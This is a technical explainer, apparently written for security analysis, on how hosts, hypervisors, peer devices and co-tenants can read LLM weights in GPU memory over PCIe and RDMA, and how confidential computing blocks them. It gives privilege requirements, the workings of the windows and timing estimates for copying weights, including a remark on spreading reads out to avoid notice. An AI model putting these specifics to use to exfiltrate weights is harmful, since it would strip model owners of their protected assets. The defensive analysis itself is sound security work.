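# How a host or peer device can read GPU memory over PCIe, and how confidential computing blocks it

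## What the host, the PCIe bus and the GPU each control

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. A company that serves the model keeps the weights in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs) while it answers requests. The GPUs are add-on devices in a server, which has its own processor (CPU), memory and operating system, and often a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. The host is that CPU, its operating system and hypervisor, and the people who administer them. PCI Express (PCIe) is the bus that connects the GPUs to the host and to other devices such as network cards.

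Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the owner of the weights often does not own the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model's owner from the service provider, typically a cloud company. It aims for a system in which the owner does not have to trust the provider, and an ordinary server falls well short of that.

### Why the weights are in plaintext

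Encryption protects model weights on a disk or a network, but not during computation, because the GPU's arithmetic units need the actual values to multiply them by the input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, and judged it not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an IBM-led study of NVIDIA's GPU security, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) conclude that code and data must end up in plaintext in GPU memory, whatever route they take there. The security of a running model therefore depends on who can read that memory.

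At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing* gives the same figure for Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 GB, so the model needs at least two. Dell's *Maximizing Llama Open Source Model Inference Performance with Tensor Parallelism* gives the same minimum. With two, each GPU holds about 70 GB of weights and has 10 GB left for everything else, chiefly the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text processed so far. NVIDIA puts this cache at about 40 GB for one user with a context of 128,000 tokens. That is twice the free memory on the two GPUs combined, so they are enough only for shorter contexts.

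*More GPUs or a Smaller Cache?* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 127.5 GB for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the difference from 140 GB probably comes from units, since 140 billion bytes is about 130 binary gigabytes. With 72 GB usable per card, the model still needs two GPUs to start. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 141 GB of memory for the H200 and 192 GB for the B200, so one H200 could just hold these weights and one B200 could hold them comfortably. The two-GPU case is still more instructive, because Gu and colleagues ran their tests on 80 GB H100s and because two GPUs that split a model this way must exchange partial results layer by layer, so data moves between devices as well as between GPU and host.

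### How a BAR makes device memory look like ordinary addresses

*Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes three kinds of address that a computer uses. Programs and the kernel (the core of the operating system) use virtual addresses. The CPU translates these into physical addresses using page tables, which are lookup tables that the kernel maintains. Devices use bus addresses, which are the same as physical addresses on some machines but not on others.

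When the server boots, its firmware divides the physical address space between system memory and ranges set aside for devices, as AMD's *Troubleshoot BAR access limitation* (2026) explains. A base address register, or BAR, is a register on the device that holds the start of one such range. Engineers also use "BAR" for the range itself, which gives access to something inside the device. A PCIe device has at most six of these registers, and a 64-bit BAR uses two of them, according to NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*.

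Miller and colleagues trace how a window becomes usable:

1. The kernel finds the device and reads the bus address from its BAR.
2. The kernel converts the bus address into a CPU physical address.
3. The device's driver, the kernel software that operates it, maps the physical address to a virtual one.

From then on, the CPU can read the device with a load, the same operation it uses to fetch a value from system memory. The address alone determines where the request goes. If it falls inside the window, the bridge between the CPU and the bus passes the request on as a PCIe read, and the device returns the bytes. The software doing the reading doesn't have to set up a transfer or start a program on the GPU. Envytools' *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs have separate windows for control registers, GPU memory and structures the driver uses, and that the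 memory window can be smaller than the memory behind it.

With direct memory access (DMA), the CPU sets up a transfer and the device copies the data. In the standard sequence that NVIDIA describes, a program requests a transfer by giving a virtual address and a length. A kernel driver has the kernel translate that range into a list of physical pages and pin them (hold them in place). The driver then programs the device's DMA engine with the list, the device moves the data, and the software releases the pages.

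A PCIe device can use DMA to read another device's BAR, which NVIDIA notes works the same way as reading system memory. A BAR window that exposes GPU memory to the CPU can therefore also expose it to a network card, provided the card can reach the address.

CPU loads and DMA pass different checks. A CPU load goes through the CPU's page tables. DMA bypasses those tables and, on machines that have one, goes through an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses a device uses and can refuse any it has no mapping for. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the IOMMU lies on the path from a device to system memory, while a CPU load into a BAR travels the other way, through the host bridge. Turning on the IOMMU therefore does not stop the host's CPU from reading a GPU window.

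### Who writes the translation tables

IOMMUs began as address translators for devices that could reach only part of memory, and isolation came later. VFIO is the framework through which Linux hands devices to programs and virtual machines. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page treats DMA as the most critical part of a secure set-up, because a device with free access to system memory endangers everything in it. It also warns that devices cannot always be isolated individually. Some bridges redirect a request from one device to another before it reaches the IOMMU, so the IOMMU cannot block it. Linux puts devices that it cannot separate into one IOMMU group, which has a single owner.

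The GPU has its own page tables, which *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA hardware. Each process that runs code on the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, gets a separate GPU virtual address space. A memory management unit on the GPU translates those addresses using the process's page tables, so the process can access only the pages they list. The tables are stored in GPU memory and are four or five levels deep. Each entry identifies a physical page and records whether it is in GPU memory or system memory.

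NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs on the CPU with the full rights of the operating system, sets up the GPU's page tables, allocates GPU memory and submits commands. Lin and colleagues count a party as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver can, such as read any GPU memory. GPU page tables keep one process from reading another's data, but they don't protect that data from the driver or anyone who controls the driver. On a server without virtual machines, the host kernel manages the page tables of the CPU and the IOMMU, and the driver loaded into that kernel manages the GPU's.

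GPU passthrough changes part of this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* defines it as assigning an entire physical GPU to one virtual machine, where only that machine's NVIDIA driver uses it. The server's IOMMU must be on, and GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection, must all go to the same virtual machine. In the running example, one virtual machine would get both cards. The host's tools can no longer monitor the GPUs, and Red Hat's *Managing GPU devices in virtual machines* adds that neither the host nor another virtual machine can use an assigned GPU at the same time.

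This assignment determines which driver operates the device, but it doesn't lock the memory. The host's software made the assignment and can undo it, and the GPU's windows are still ranges in the host's physical address space.

### Confidential VMs, authenticated encryption and attestation

Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host traditionally has unlimited access to the data of its guest, the system running inside a virtual machine. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory and processor state the CPU protects from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to Gu and colleagues, each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The host can still start and stop the VM or deny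 it resources, and Reshetova and Bilbao write that the technology is not meant to defend against such denial of service.

The protection covers only the CPU and the VM's private memory. Devices are treated as untrusted, so they may not use DMA on that memory. Instead, the VM encrypts data in software and copies it to a buffer outside private memory, where the device can read it. This works for a disk or a network card, which can store or forward ciphertext. A GPU has to compute on the decrypted data, so it needs its own protection. NVIDIA's confidential mode provides this protection and blocks host access to protected GPU memory.

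Data moving between a confidential VM and a GPU crosses a bus that the host controls. Even if the data is encrypted, the host could alter it without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption encrypts a message and attaches a short tag that depends on both the message and a secret key. The receiver checks the tag and rejects the message if anyone without the key has changed even one bit. An old message still passes this check if it is resent, so protocols usually add a counter to detect repeats.

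Attestation lets a remote party check a system before giving it a secret. The hardware takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software and firmware it has loaded, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner of the weights compares the measurements with the expected values and releases the decryption key only if they match. The host usually supplies a confidential VM's firmware, kernel and start-up settings, and Reshetova and Bilbao treat all of these as untrusted until attestation has confirmed them.

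### Who might read the memory

Six kinds of adversary come into question, and they begin with very different powers.

| Adversary | Privilege at the start |
|---|---|
| Root user on the host | Full administrative rights on the server's operating system, including the right to load kernel code |
| Hypervisor operator | Control over virtual machines, their memory and the devices they receive |
| Malicious driver | Code running in kernel mode, on the host or inside the virtual machine |
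| Peer device | A connection to the PCIe bus and the ability to issue reads and writes; no account on the server |
| Another tenant | Permission to run ordinary CUDA programs on the same GPU |
| Person with physical access | The server itself within reach; no login |

The root user and the hypervisor operator are often the same person. When Linux serves as the hypervisor, root on the host can do nearly everything the hypervisor can. In a rented cloud, the operator is the provider's staff or an intruder who has taken over their systems. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's confidential service, states that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. Software isolation cannot stop people with this access because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, one kernel module can disable the isolation that another provides.

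What a malicious driver can do depends on where it runs. A driver in the host kernel has roughly the power of root. With passthrough, the GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine. A malicious driver there is already past the defences, because a confidential VM has full rights to configure its GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the confidential VM has also undermined the GPU's protection.

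A peer device may be a network card with altered firmware, or an unmodified card controlled by an attacker who has already taken over the host. It must be able to reach the address it wants to read. AMD gives the example of a device limited to 44-bit addresses, which cannot use a BAR above that limit. AMD treats this as a fault to fix in the server's settings, and administrators who want fast transfers between devices will fix it, so it is weak protection.

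Another tenant starts with the least access but has recently gained the most. Lin and colleagues ran an unprivileged CUDA program on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They corrupted the GPU's page tables using Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. That gave them read and write access to all of the card's memory, from which they extracted another process's language-model weights. They also gained root on the host with the IOMMU enabled. The attack required error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off, and they found two cloud providers that turn it off by default. That default is understandable, since ECC can reduce speed by up to 10% and capacity by 6%.

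*GPUThor* (2026), published four months later, attacks cards with ECC enabled, again from an unprivileged program on a time-shared GPU. Both attacks target GDDR6 memory. The H100 uses HBM instead, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM. A tenant also needs a shared GPU to launch the attack, and a GPU passed through whole to one virtual machine has only one tenant.

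In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's confidential mode, the adversary can watch and alter traffic on the links between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, move a GPU from one confidential VM to another, and remove it from the server. The model excludes cutting open the package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

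## The address windows through which a CPU reads GPU memory

The root user and the hypervisor operator have the most direct route to the weights, because they control the CPU, which can read GPU memory with ordinary loads. On an NVIDIA GPU, BAR0 is the window for control registers, BAR1 is for GPU memory, and BAR2 is for the driver's own structures. The CPU can reach GPU memory through any of the three, so closing BAR1 alone would not protect the weights.

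Much of the public detail on these windows comes from Nova, an open-source Linux driver that NVIDIA is writing in Rust. The 16 patches in *[PATCH v1 00/16] Introduce page table types, vmm and bar1 mapping support* (Fernandes, 2026), posted in May 2026, add GPU page tables, a manager for GPU virtual addresses, and CPU access through BAR1. Some of the code they depend on was not yet in the kernel then. Code for Hopper, the H100's generation of chips, and its successor, Blackwell, landed in August, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026). Part of Nova's support for sharing a GPU among virtual machines enters Linux 7.5, and the rest will come in 7.6 at the earliest, according to Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026).

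Nova is unfinished, but that matters little here because its code has to match the hardware to work, and Fernandes's series includes self-tests of CPU access to GPU memory through BAR1.

### BAR0 and its sliding window

The CPU controls the GPU through BAR0, which Envytools describes as a mostly empty 16 MiB area where each GPU engine has its own group of registers. Software starts, stops and configures the engines by reading and writing these registers. BAR0 also provides another way to access most of what the other windows reach, including GPU memory.

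PRAMIN is a 1 MiB region of BAR0 through which the CPU can read GPU memory, 1 MiB at a time. Nova's documentation page *PRAMIN aperture mechanism* calls it a sliding window. The driver sets the window's starting position in GPU memory, and reads within the region return data from that position onwards. To read a different part of memory, the driver moves the window.

The position is a 24-bit number that counts in steps of 64 KiB. If the number is *n* and the CPU reads *d* bytes into the window, the GPU memory address is

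*n* × 64 KiB + *d*.

A 24-bit number has 2²⁴ possible values, and 2²⁴ × 64 KiB is 1 TiB. That is more than five times the 192 GB on a B200, so the window can move to any part of the card's memory.

PRAMIN exists because the driver cannot write to GPU memory through virtual addresses until the GPU's memory management unit has page tables, and those tables belong in GPU memory. Fernandes (2025), in *[PATCH 0/7] Pre-requisite patches for mm and irq in nova-core*, gives this as the reason Nova needs PRAMIN before anything else in its memory management. The window takes physical addresses, so it works before the driver has written any page table entries.

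PRAMIN matters for the security of the weights because it lacks the page table that BAR1 uses, which exposes a page only if an entry points to it. Software that can read and write BAR0 can therefore use PRAMIN to read any part of GPU memory, including the page tables that isolate GPU processes from each other.

The documentation describes the mechanism as of Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and warns that later chips may differ. Fernandes expected Nova's memory management, including PRAMIN, to work on Blackwell once other patches for those chips were in place (*[PATCH v9 00/23] gpu* Fernandes). PRAMIN therefore probably still exists in some form on current data-centre GPUs, although the details may have changed.

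### One read through BAR1

BAR1 is far larger than PRAMIN, and the GPU normally uses page tables to translate each BAR1 address into a memory address. According to envytools, older chips, and newer ones with translation switched off, map each position in BAR1 to the same position in GPU memory.

Fernandes (2026), in *[PATCH v1 15/16] gpu*, shows how Nova sets this up. The GPU's firmware gives the driver the location of BAR1's page directory, the top level of its page tables. To make some GPU memory visible, the driver chooses the physical pages, finds a free range in the window, and writes page table entries that map the range to those pages. The pages can be scattered across GPU memory but appear as one continuous block through the window. The driver can make the block writable or read-only.

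Suppose that some of a model's weights begin 50 GiB into GPU memory, and that the driver has mapped them at a point 3 MiB into BAR1. When the CPU reads the first value, the following happens:

1. Software on the CPU issues a load from a virtual address. The CPU's page tables turn it into a physical address, 3 MiB past the start of the range assigned to BAR1.
2. That address lies outside system memory, so the host bridge sends a read request over PCIe, with the corresponding bus address.
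3. The GPU recognises the bus address as part of BAR1 and subtracts the start of the window, which leaves an offset of 3 MiB.
4. The GPU's memory management unit treats this offset as a virtual address and looks it up in BAR1's page tables. The entry there gives the physical page at 50 GiB.
5. The GPU fetches the bytes and returns them over PCIe in a reply called a completion. The CPU receives the value and the load ends.

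When a CPU reads GPU memory through BAR1, the read passes through two sets of page tables, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. Neither set belongs to the GPU process that owns the weights, so the limits on that process don't apply to the read. The driver writes the entries in BAR1's tables on the GPU, and an entry can point to a page of any process.

Nova normally uses BAR1 to submit work and to give a program CPU access to its own GPU buffers. To submit work, the program uses a small shared area to tell the GPU that new commands are waiting. A network card's read follows the same path from step 3 onward.

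### BAR2 and the numbering of the windows

BAR2 works like BAR1 but has separate address translation. According to envytools, drivers commonly use BAR2 to map control structures for the kernel and leave BAR1 for memory that user programs may see. Fernandes (2026), in *[PATCH v12 01/22] gpu* confirms that the translation is still separate on current hardware, where the firmware reports different page directories for BAR1 and BAR2.

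Separating BAR1 from BAR2 is convenient for the driver, because a shortage of space in BAR1 can't block access to the driver's own structures. The separation doesn't protect against the driver itself, since whoever controls BAR2's page tables can point them at the weights. BAR2's small size, 32 MiB on the data-centre cards below, doesn't prevent this, but it does mean the window has to be remapped more often.

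NVIDIA's BAR numbers often differ from those in a Linux device listing, because a 64-bit BAR takes up two numbers in the listing. On chips from the Maxwell generation to Ada, BAR0 is 32-bit, so BAR1 is at index 1 in Linux. On Blackwell, and on some Ampere and Hopper products, BAR0 is 64-bit, so BAR1 is at index 2 and the third window is at index 4. NVIDIA's documents sometimes call this third window BAR3, so the same window can have three different numbers.

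### How many positions it takes to cover the memory

A window smaller than GPU memory delays a reader but doesn't stop one, because the reader can move it. The number of positions needed is the size of the memory divided by the size of the window, rounded up:

| Window | Positions to cover 80 GiB |
|---|---|
| 1 MiB (PRAMIN) | 81,920 |
| 32 MiB (BAR2 on current cards) | 2,560 |
| 256 MiB (a small memory BAR) | 320 |
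| 80 GiB or more | 1 |

In the running example, each of the two H100s holds about 70 GB of weights. If the weights fill one continuous block, reading all of them requires 66,758 positions of a 1 MiB window or 261 positions of a 256 MiB window.

Moving the PRAMIN window takes a change to one register, while moving BAR1 or BAR2 takes new entries in the GPU's page tables. Both take little time compared with the reading itself. NVIDIA's *GDRCopy*, a library that lets the CPU copy data to and from GPU memory through BAR1, includes measurements from a V100, a data-centre GPU three generations older than Blackwell. In those measurements, preparing a 64 KiB buffer for CPU access took about 1.3 milliseconds. If each of 320 window positions took as long, the total would be under half a second. Larger buffers may take longer, but moving the window would take longer than reading through it only if the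 window were very small.

### BAR1 sizes and resizable BAR

On current data-centre GPUs, BAR1 rarely needs to be moved. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 PCIe card lists a 128 GiB BAR1, and a kernel log in the forum thread *H100 PCIe, NVIDIA-SMI has failed* shows an address range of that size. *Why does an NVIDIA H100 80GB card offer 85.52 GB?* reproduces the output of NVIDIA's management tool on a server with eight H100s. For the first card, the tool lists 81,559 MiB of memory and 131,072 MiB of BAR1, which makes the window 1.6 times as large as the memory behind it.

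The window sizes for Blackwell come from people who have run the machines. *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (Yucesoy and Satzger, 2025) lists the windows of a B200 in the servers of their cloud company, Ubicloud. *DGX B300 GPU passthrough on Proxmox*, a forum post by ugurbas, gives the same kind of listing for a B300.

| GPU | BAR0 | BAR1 | BAR2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
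| H100 PCIe | 16 MiB | 128 GiB | 32 MiB | NVIDIA |
| B200 | 64 MiB | 256 GiB | 32 MiB | Yucesoy and Satzger |
| B300 | 64 MiB | 512 GiB | 32 MiB | ugurbas |

The H200's BAR1 size is harder to determine. In its notes on virtual GPUs, NVIDIA lists how much device address space a large virtual machine must set aside for each model: 256 GB for the H100, 512 GB for the H200, and 768 GB for both the B200 and the B300. These figures are not BAR1 sizes, and they aren't a fixed multiple of them, since the B200 and B300 have the same figure but different BAR1 sizes. However, BAR sizes are powers of two, so a window covering all of the H200's 141 GB would need to be at least 256 GiB.

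According to AMD, modern servers usually reserve one address range for devices below 4 GB, for compatibility with 32-bit addressing, and one or more above it. A 128 GiB window fits only above 4 GB, and a firmware option called Above 4G Decoding allows the firmware to place it there.

Resizable BAR, a PCIe feature, lets the system choose the window's size. The device lists the sizes it supports, and the firmware or operating system picks one and assigns an address range of that size. The B300 in ugurbas's listing supports 14 sizes, doubling from 64 MiB to 512 GiB, and was using the largest. Before the feature existed, the hardware fixed the size, as on the cards envytools describes, which set it by straps (physical settings on the board).

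A small BAR1 is not a safeguard. At the B300's minimum of 64 MiB, a driver could easily cover 80 GiB by moving the window through 1,280 positions, and PRAMIN would still be available. The size of the window is a matter of convenience and compatibility. Even a full-size BAR1 exposes only the pages that have an entry in the GPU's tables.

Some GPUs have additional windows. The H100 can present itself as up to 32 virtual functions, which appear on the bus as separate devices so that virtual machines can share the card. In the H100 kernel log, each virtual function has its own 4 GiB BAR1, and the 32 together take another 128 GiB of address space. Older cards also had I/O ports, described by envytools, through which software could indirectly reach BAR0 and up to 4 GB of GPU memory. The B200 and B300 listings show the three main windows and no I/O ports.

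### AMD and GPUs without a PCIe boundary

AMD's GPUs arrange the same functions differently, with one BAR for GPU memory, a second for doorbells (small areas where software signals that new work is waiting) and a third for control registers. AMD documents the memory BAR as 8 GB or 16 GB, depending on the GPU, but also says it is generally as large as the GPU's memory. Its example is an older Radeon card with a 256 MiB memory window, a 2 MiB doorbell window and 256 KiB of registers. When an AMD card has a full-size BAR, the CPU can read all of the card's memory through a single window using load instructions, as with an H100.

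Some recent NVIDIA systems don't need a window. NVIDIA's *Mixed Coherency Environment* describes the DGX Station GB300, in which a Grace CPU and a Blackwell Ultra GPU share a single address space and the hardware keeps their views of memory consistent. The CPU can read the GPU's memory much as it reads its own. An ordinary graphics card added to the same machine still connects over PCIe and has BARs.

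### How long a full read takes

CPU reads through BAR1 are slow, and writes are not. On the V100, NVIDIA measured about 530 MB/s for reading and 9,600 MB/s for writing, a difference of 18 times. When the CPU writes, it can gather many small values into one larger transfer and carry on without waiting. When it reads, it must wait for each reply. NVIDIA puts the slowness down to the fact that the CPU cannot prefetch from this mapping, so the bus carries many small requests where it could have carried a few long ones. (Device listings do mark BAR1 as "prefetchable", but that label only means that reading has no side effects. It doesn't make the CPU read ahead.)

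The rate was somewhat lower for large blocks. Reading 16 MiB took 36.8 milliseconds, or about 456 MB/s. A user in the forum thread *Device Memory Bandwidth* read from another V100 at only 323 MB/s but wrote to it at 9,745 MB/s, and found NVIDIA's normal copy function faster. Which CPU does the reading matters less. On a server with two CPUs, NVIDIA measured 548 MB/s from one and 521 MB/s from the other.

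NVIDIA's normal copy function uses the copy engine, the GPU's own DMA unit, which moves data in long transfers and doesn't make the CPU wait for each value. PCIe has the same capacity in both directions, so the V100's write rate gives a cautious estimate of how fast its copy engine could read. For newer cards, the link speed sets an upper limit. The B300's link runs at 64 gigatransfers per second on each of 16 lanes, or 128 GB/s before overhead. The H100's PCIe 5.0 link runs at half that rate.

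| Method | Rate | Time for 80 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| CPU reads through BAR1, V100, small blocks | 530 MB/s (measured) | about 2.6 minutes |
| CPU reads through BAR1, V100, 16 MiB blocks | 456 MB/s (measured) | about 3.1 minutes |
| CPU reads through BAR1, second V100 | 323 MB/s (measured) | just over 4 minutes |
| DMA at the V100's write rate | 9,600 MB/s (estimate) | about 9 seconds |
| DMA at the H100's link limit | 64 GB/s (upper bound) | 1.3 seconds |
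| DMA at the B300's link limit | 128 GB/s (upper bound) | 0.7 seconds |

An intruder with the necessary access doesn't need DMA to copy the weights. A company may keep a model loaded for days, so four minutes is short by comparison, and the intruder could spread the reading over hours to make it less conspicuous. The CPU figures come from a card launched in 2017, and a newer server may do better or worse, but the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

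According to Envytools, software should access BAR0's registers 32 bits at a time. If the same holds for PRAMIN, each read returns 4 bytes. On the V100, reads of 16 bytes or fewer through BAR1 took between 0.9 and 1.7 microseconds. At that rate, one CPU core would need roughly five to ten hours to read 80 GiB through PRAMIN, and would spend nearly all of that time waiting for replies rather than moving the window. This rough estimate relies on another window's timing, but it suggests that PRAMIN suits page tables and small structures far better than whole models. Software that can rewrite BAR1's page tables through PRAMIN could still do that first, then read through the faster BAR1 window.

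For very small transfers, the CPU is faster at copying data through BAR1 because it doesn't have to set up a DMA transfer. A small copy to the GPU takes about 1 microsecond this way, compared with 7 microseconds using the normal function, according to NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GDRCopy*. Programs that exchange many short messages with a GPU therefore use BAR1.

### What privilege each window needs

An ordinary program can read GPU memory through BAR1, but only the part the driver makes available to it. Installing GDRCopy, for example, requires root because it includes a kernel module. Once the module is running, an ordinary program can map GPU memory that it has allocated through CUDA and read it like system memory. To read another program's weights, someone would have to change BAR1's page tables, which requires the same level of access as the driver.

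| Window | How it finds GPU memory | Who can use it to read any GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| BAR0, through PRAMIN | Physical addresses, 1 MiB at a time | Kernel code, or root if the kernel lets it map BAR0 |
| BAR1 | Page tables reserved for BAR1 | Kernel code that can write those tables |
| BAR2 | A separate set of page tables | Kernel code that can write those tables |

On a server without virtual machines, root can normally load kernel code and so meets every condition in the table. Linux can also let a program running as root map a BAR directly, within limits set by the kernel's configuration.

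With GPU passthrough, the guest's driver writes BAR1's page tables. Yucesoy and Satzger found that QEMU, the program on the host that runs the virtual machine, maps the whole of BAR1 into the guest by default. Eight B200s take up about 2 TiB of the guest's address space, and with older versions of QEMU the mapping was so slow that some virtual machines took over an hour to start. The host also controls which windows the guest gets. In ugurbas's case, the host listed a 512 GiB BAR1 for the B300, but it did not appear in the virtual machine, and the guest's driver did not start.

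A host that reads BAR1 during passthrough sees only what the guest's driver has mapped there, which may not include the weights. The PRAMIN window in BAR0 doesn't depend on those mappings, so a host that takes control of BAR0 should be able to read the rest of GPU memory.

Yucesoy and Satzger also tried running without the direct mapping. QEMU then handles each access to the window itself, which is much slower, but most AI training and inference workloads slowed little or not at all because they move their data by DMA and rarely access BAR1. A security mode that blocked host access to the window would therefore slow these workloads very little, as long as DMA could still transfer the data safely.

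## How network cards and other GPUs read GPU memory directly

When a model runs on several servers, its GPUs constantly exchange results over the network. A network card that reads GPU memory directly avoids copying the data through the host. NVIDIA's method for this is GPUDirect RDMA. RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one machine read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. RDMA runs over InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers, or over Ethernet in a version called RoCE.

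NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) traces the method to CUDA 5.0 and Kepler GPUs, and says that video capture devices and storage adapters can use it too. The method needs only standard PCIe features, since the network card reads through BAR1 as a CPU does. Unlike with a CPU read, a machine elsewhere in the data centre can read the owner's weights this way, and no software on the server has to run while it does.

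### From an allocation to a registered buffer

Linux can pin a program's system memory for DMA, but its usual pinning functions don't work on GPU memory. NVIDIA's driver therefore offers its own functions to other kernel modules. The central one, `nvidia_p2p_get_pages`, takes a range of GPU virtual addresses and makes the pages behind it accessible to another device. A buffer becomes readable in six steps:

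1. A program allocates GPU memory through CUDA and gets back a GPU virtual address. The CPU cannot read from this address, and a program that tries will crash.
2. The program gives the address to a communication library. The library asks CUDA whether the address refers to GPU memory or system memory, because the two need different pinning functions.
3. The library passes the address and length to the network card's kernel driver, which calls `nvidia_p2p_get_pages`, either itself or through a helper module.
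4. NVIDIA's driver checks the request, pins the pages and maps them into BAR1. It returns a list of the pages' physical addresses within the window.
5. On machines where devices and the CPU use different addresses for the same window, a second function turns the list into bus addresses that the card can use.
6. The card's driver registers the buffer. The card then has a record of the addresses, the length and the permitted operations, and it issues keys for the buffer.

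From then on, a request from the network contains a virtual address, a length and a key. The card checks them, looks up the bus address, sends PCIe reads to BAR1 and puts the replies into network packets. In an example test from NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*, one server wrote to GPU memory in another at about 92 Gbit/s, or 11.5 GB/s. At that rate, 80 GiB takes about 7.5 seconds, compared with minutes for a CPU reading through BAR1.

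GPU code that runs during a transfer may see new data late or out of order, so NVIDIA tells programmers to synchronise through CUDA. Someone copying weights doesn't have this problem, because the weights don't change while the model answers requests.

The CPU doesn't have to start each transfer. According to *SigmaTrace* (2026), the queues that hold the network card's instructions can be in GPU memory. A program on the GPU can write an instruction there and then alert the card through its doorbell, a register in the card's BAR. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, recently gained this ability. AMD's rocSHMEM library works similarly, but AMD's counterpart to NCCL still relies on CPU threads for network operations.

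On servers that combine NVIDIA's Grace CPU with Blackwell GPUs, the network card appears on the bus twice. NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* explains that direct transfers between the card and GPU memory would normally need a PCIe address translation service that Grace doesn't support. The ConnectX-8 network card avoids this need with Data Direct, a separate PCIe function in a different branch of the bus from the card's main function. An administrator who wants to restrict the card's access to the GPU therefore has to find and restrict both functions.

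### nvidia-peermem and dma-buf

Linux has two ways to give a network card access to GPU memory. The older one uses `nvidia-peermem`, a helper module that comes with NVIDIA's GPU driver. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the module registers the GPU with the kernel's InfiniBand software through PeerDirect, an interface that NVIDIA's network driver package adds to the kernel. Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought, originally maintained the module. It doesn't load automatically, so someone with root access has to load it. After that, programs without root access can register their own GPU memory.

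The newer route is dma-buf, the Linux kernel's general system for sharing buffers between drivers. One driver exports a buffer as a file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file or similar object. Another driver uses that number to import the buffer. For RDMA, a function described in the *ibv_reg_mr(3)* manual page registers the buffer with the network card and sets whether remote machines may read it, write to it or both.

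NVIDIA recommends dma-buf. The two routes need different software:

| Requirement | `nvidia-peermem` | dma-buf |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU driver | Any supported driver | The version with open-source kernel modules |
| CUDA | No minimum | 11.7 |
| GPU generation | No minimum among supported data-centre and RTX cards | Turing (2018) |
| Linux kernel | No minimum | 5.12 |
| Network driver | NVIDIA's own package | The one in the Linux distribution is enough |

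Linux distributions are also moving to dma-buf. *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths*, a notice to Ubuntu users, tells owners of Ampere and Hopper GPUs to use dma-buf from kernel 6.8 onwards, although Ubuntu's separate NVIDIA-optimised kernel keeps the older method.

On a current system with the open driver, network cards can reach the GPUs even when `nvidia-peermem` isn't loaded, so an auditor can't rule out this access just because the module is missing.

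NVIDIA engineers have also proposed direct transfers for Nouveau, the older open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs. *nouveau/dmem* (Maman, 2024) would have the driver make the whole of BAR1 available to Linux's peer-to-peer system at start-up and map individual pages of GPU memory when a device requests them. The proposal is mainly intended for network cards.

### Page size, BAR space and freed memory

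NVIDIA's driver typically maps GPU memory into BAR1 in 64 KB pages, 16 times the usual CPU page size of 4 KB. In the running example, pinning the 70 GB of weights on one H100 takes about 1.07 million pages. The driver maps only whole pages, so mapping a 4 KB buffer also maps the other 60 KB of its page. A network card that works as intended refuses remote requests outside the registered 4 KB, but a device with malicious firmware could read the whole page.

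BAR space once limited how much GPU memory another device could reach. The smallest window on Kepler GPUs was 256 MB, and the driver reserved 32 MB of it, leaving 224 MB for all buffers. Before CUDA 7.0, the driver also used more BAR space each time a program pinned the same memory again. Copying 70 GB through such a window would have meant pinning and unpinning about 300 portions in turn. The H100's 128 GiB window is larger than its memory, so a program can pin all the model weights at once and leave them pinned.

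NVIDIA warns that pinning memory can take milliseconds and advises libraries to keep a buffer pinned after a transfer in case they need it again. Many libraries cache pinned buffers and release the least recently used ones only when space runs short. Pages can therefore stay readable long after the transfer ends.

When a program frees its GPU memory or exits, the network card must stop using that memory. A driver that calls `nvidia_p2p_get_pages` must therefore supply a callback, a function that NVIDIA's driver calls when it revokes access. The callback waits for unfinished transfers and clears the card's records. NVIDIA's driver removes the pages from BAR1 only after the callback returns.

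This arrangement depends on the other driver removing old addresses from the card. If a faulty driver left them there, the card could keep reading the same positions in BAR1 after NVIDIA's driver had given those positions to another buffer. Some NVIDIA driver releases from R515 to R535 also had a fault that could crash the kernel if a revocation and a normal release happened at the same moment.

NVIDIA offers a second pair of functions for drivers whose mappings should not be revoked. These functions handle persistent mappings, which have no callback. A persistent mapping lasts until the module that requested it releases it.

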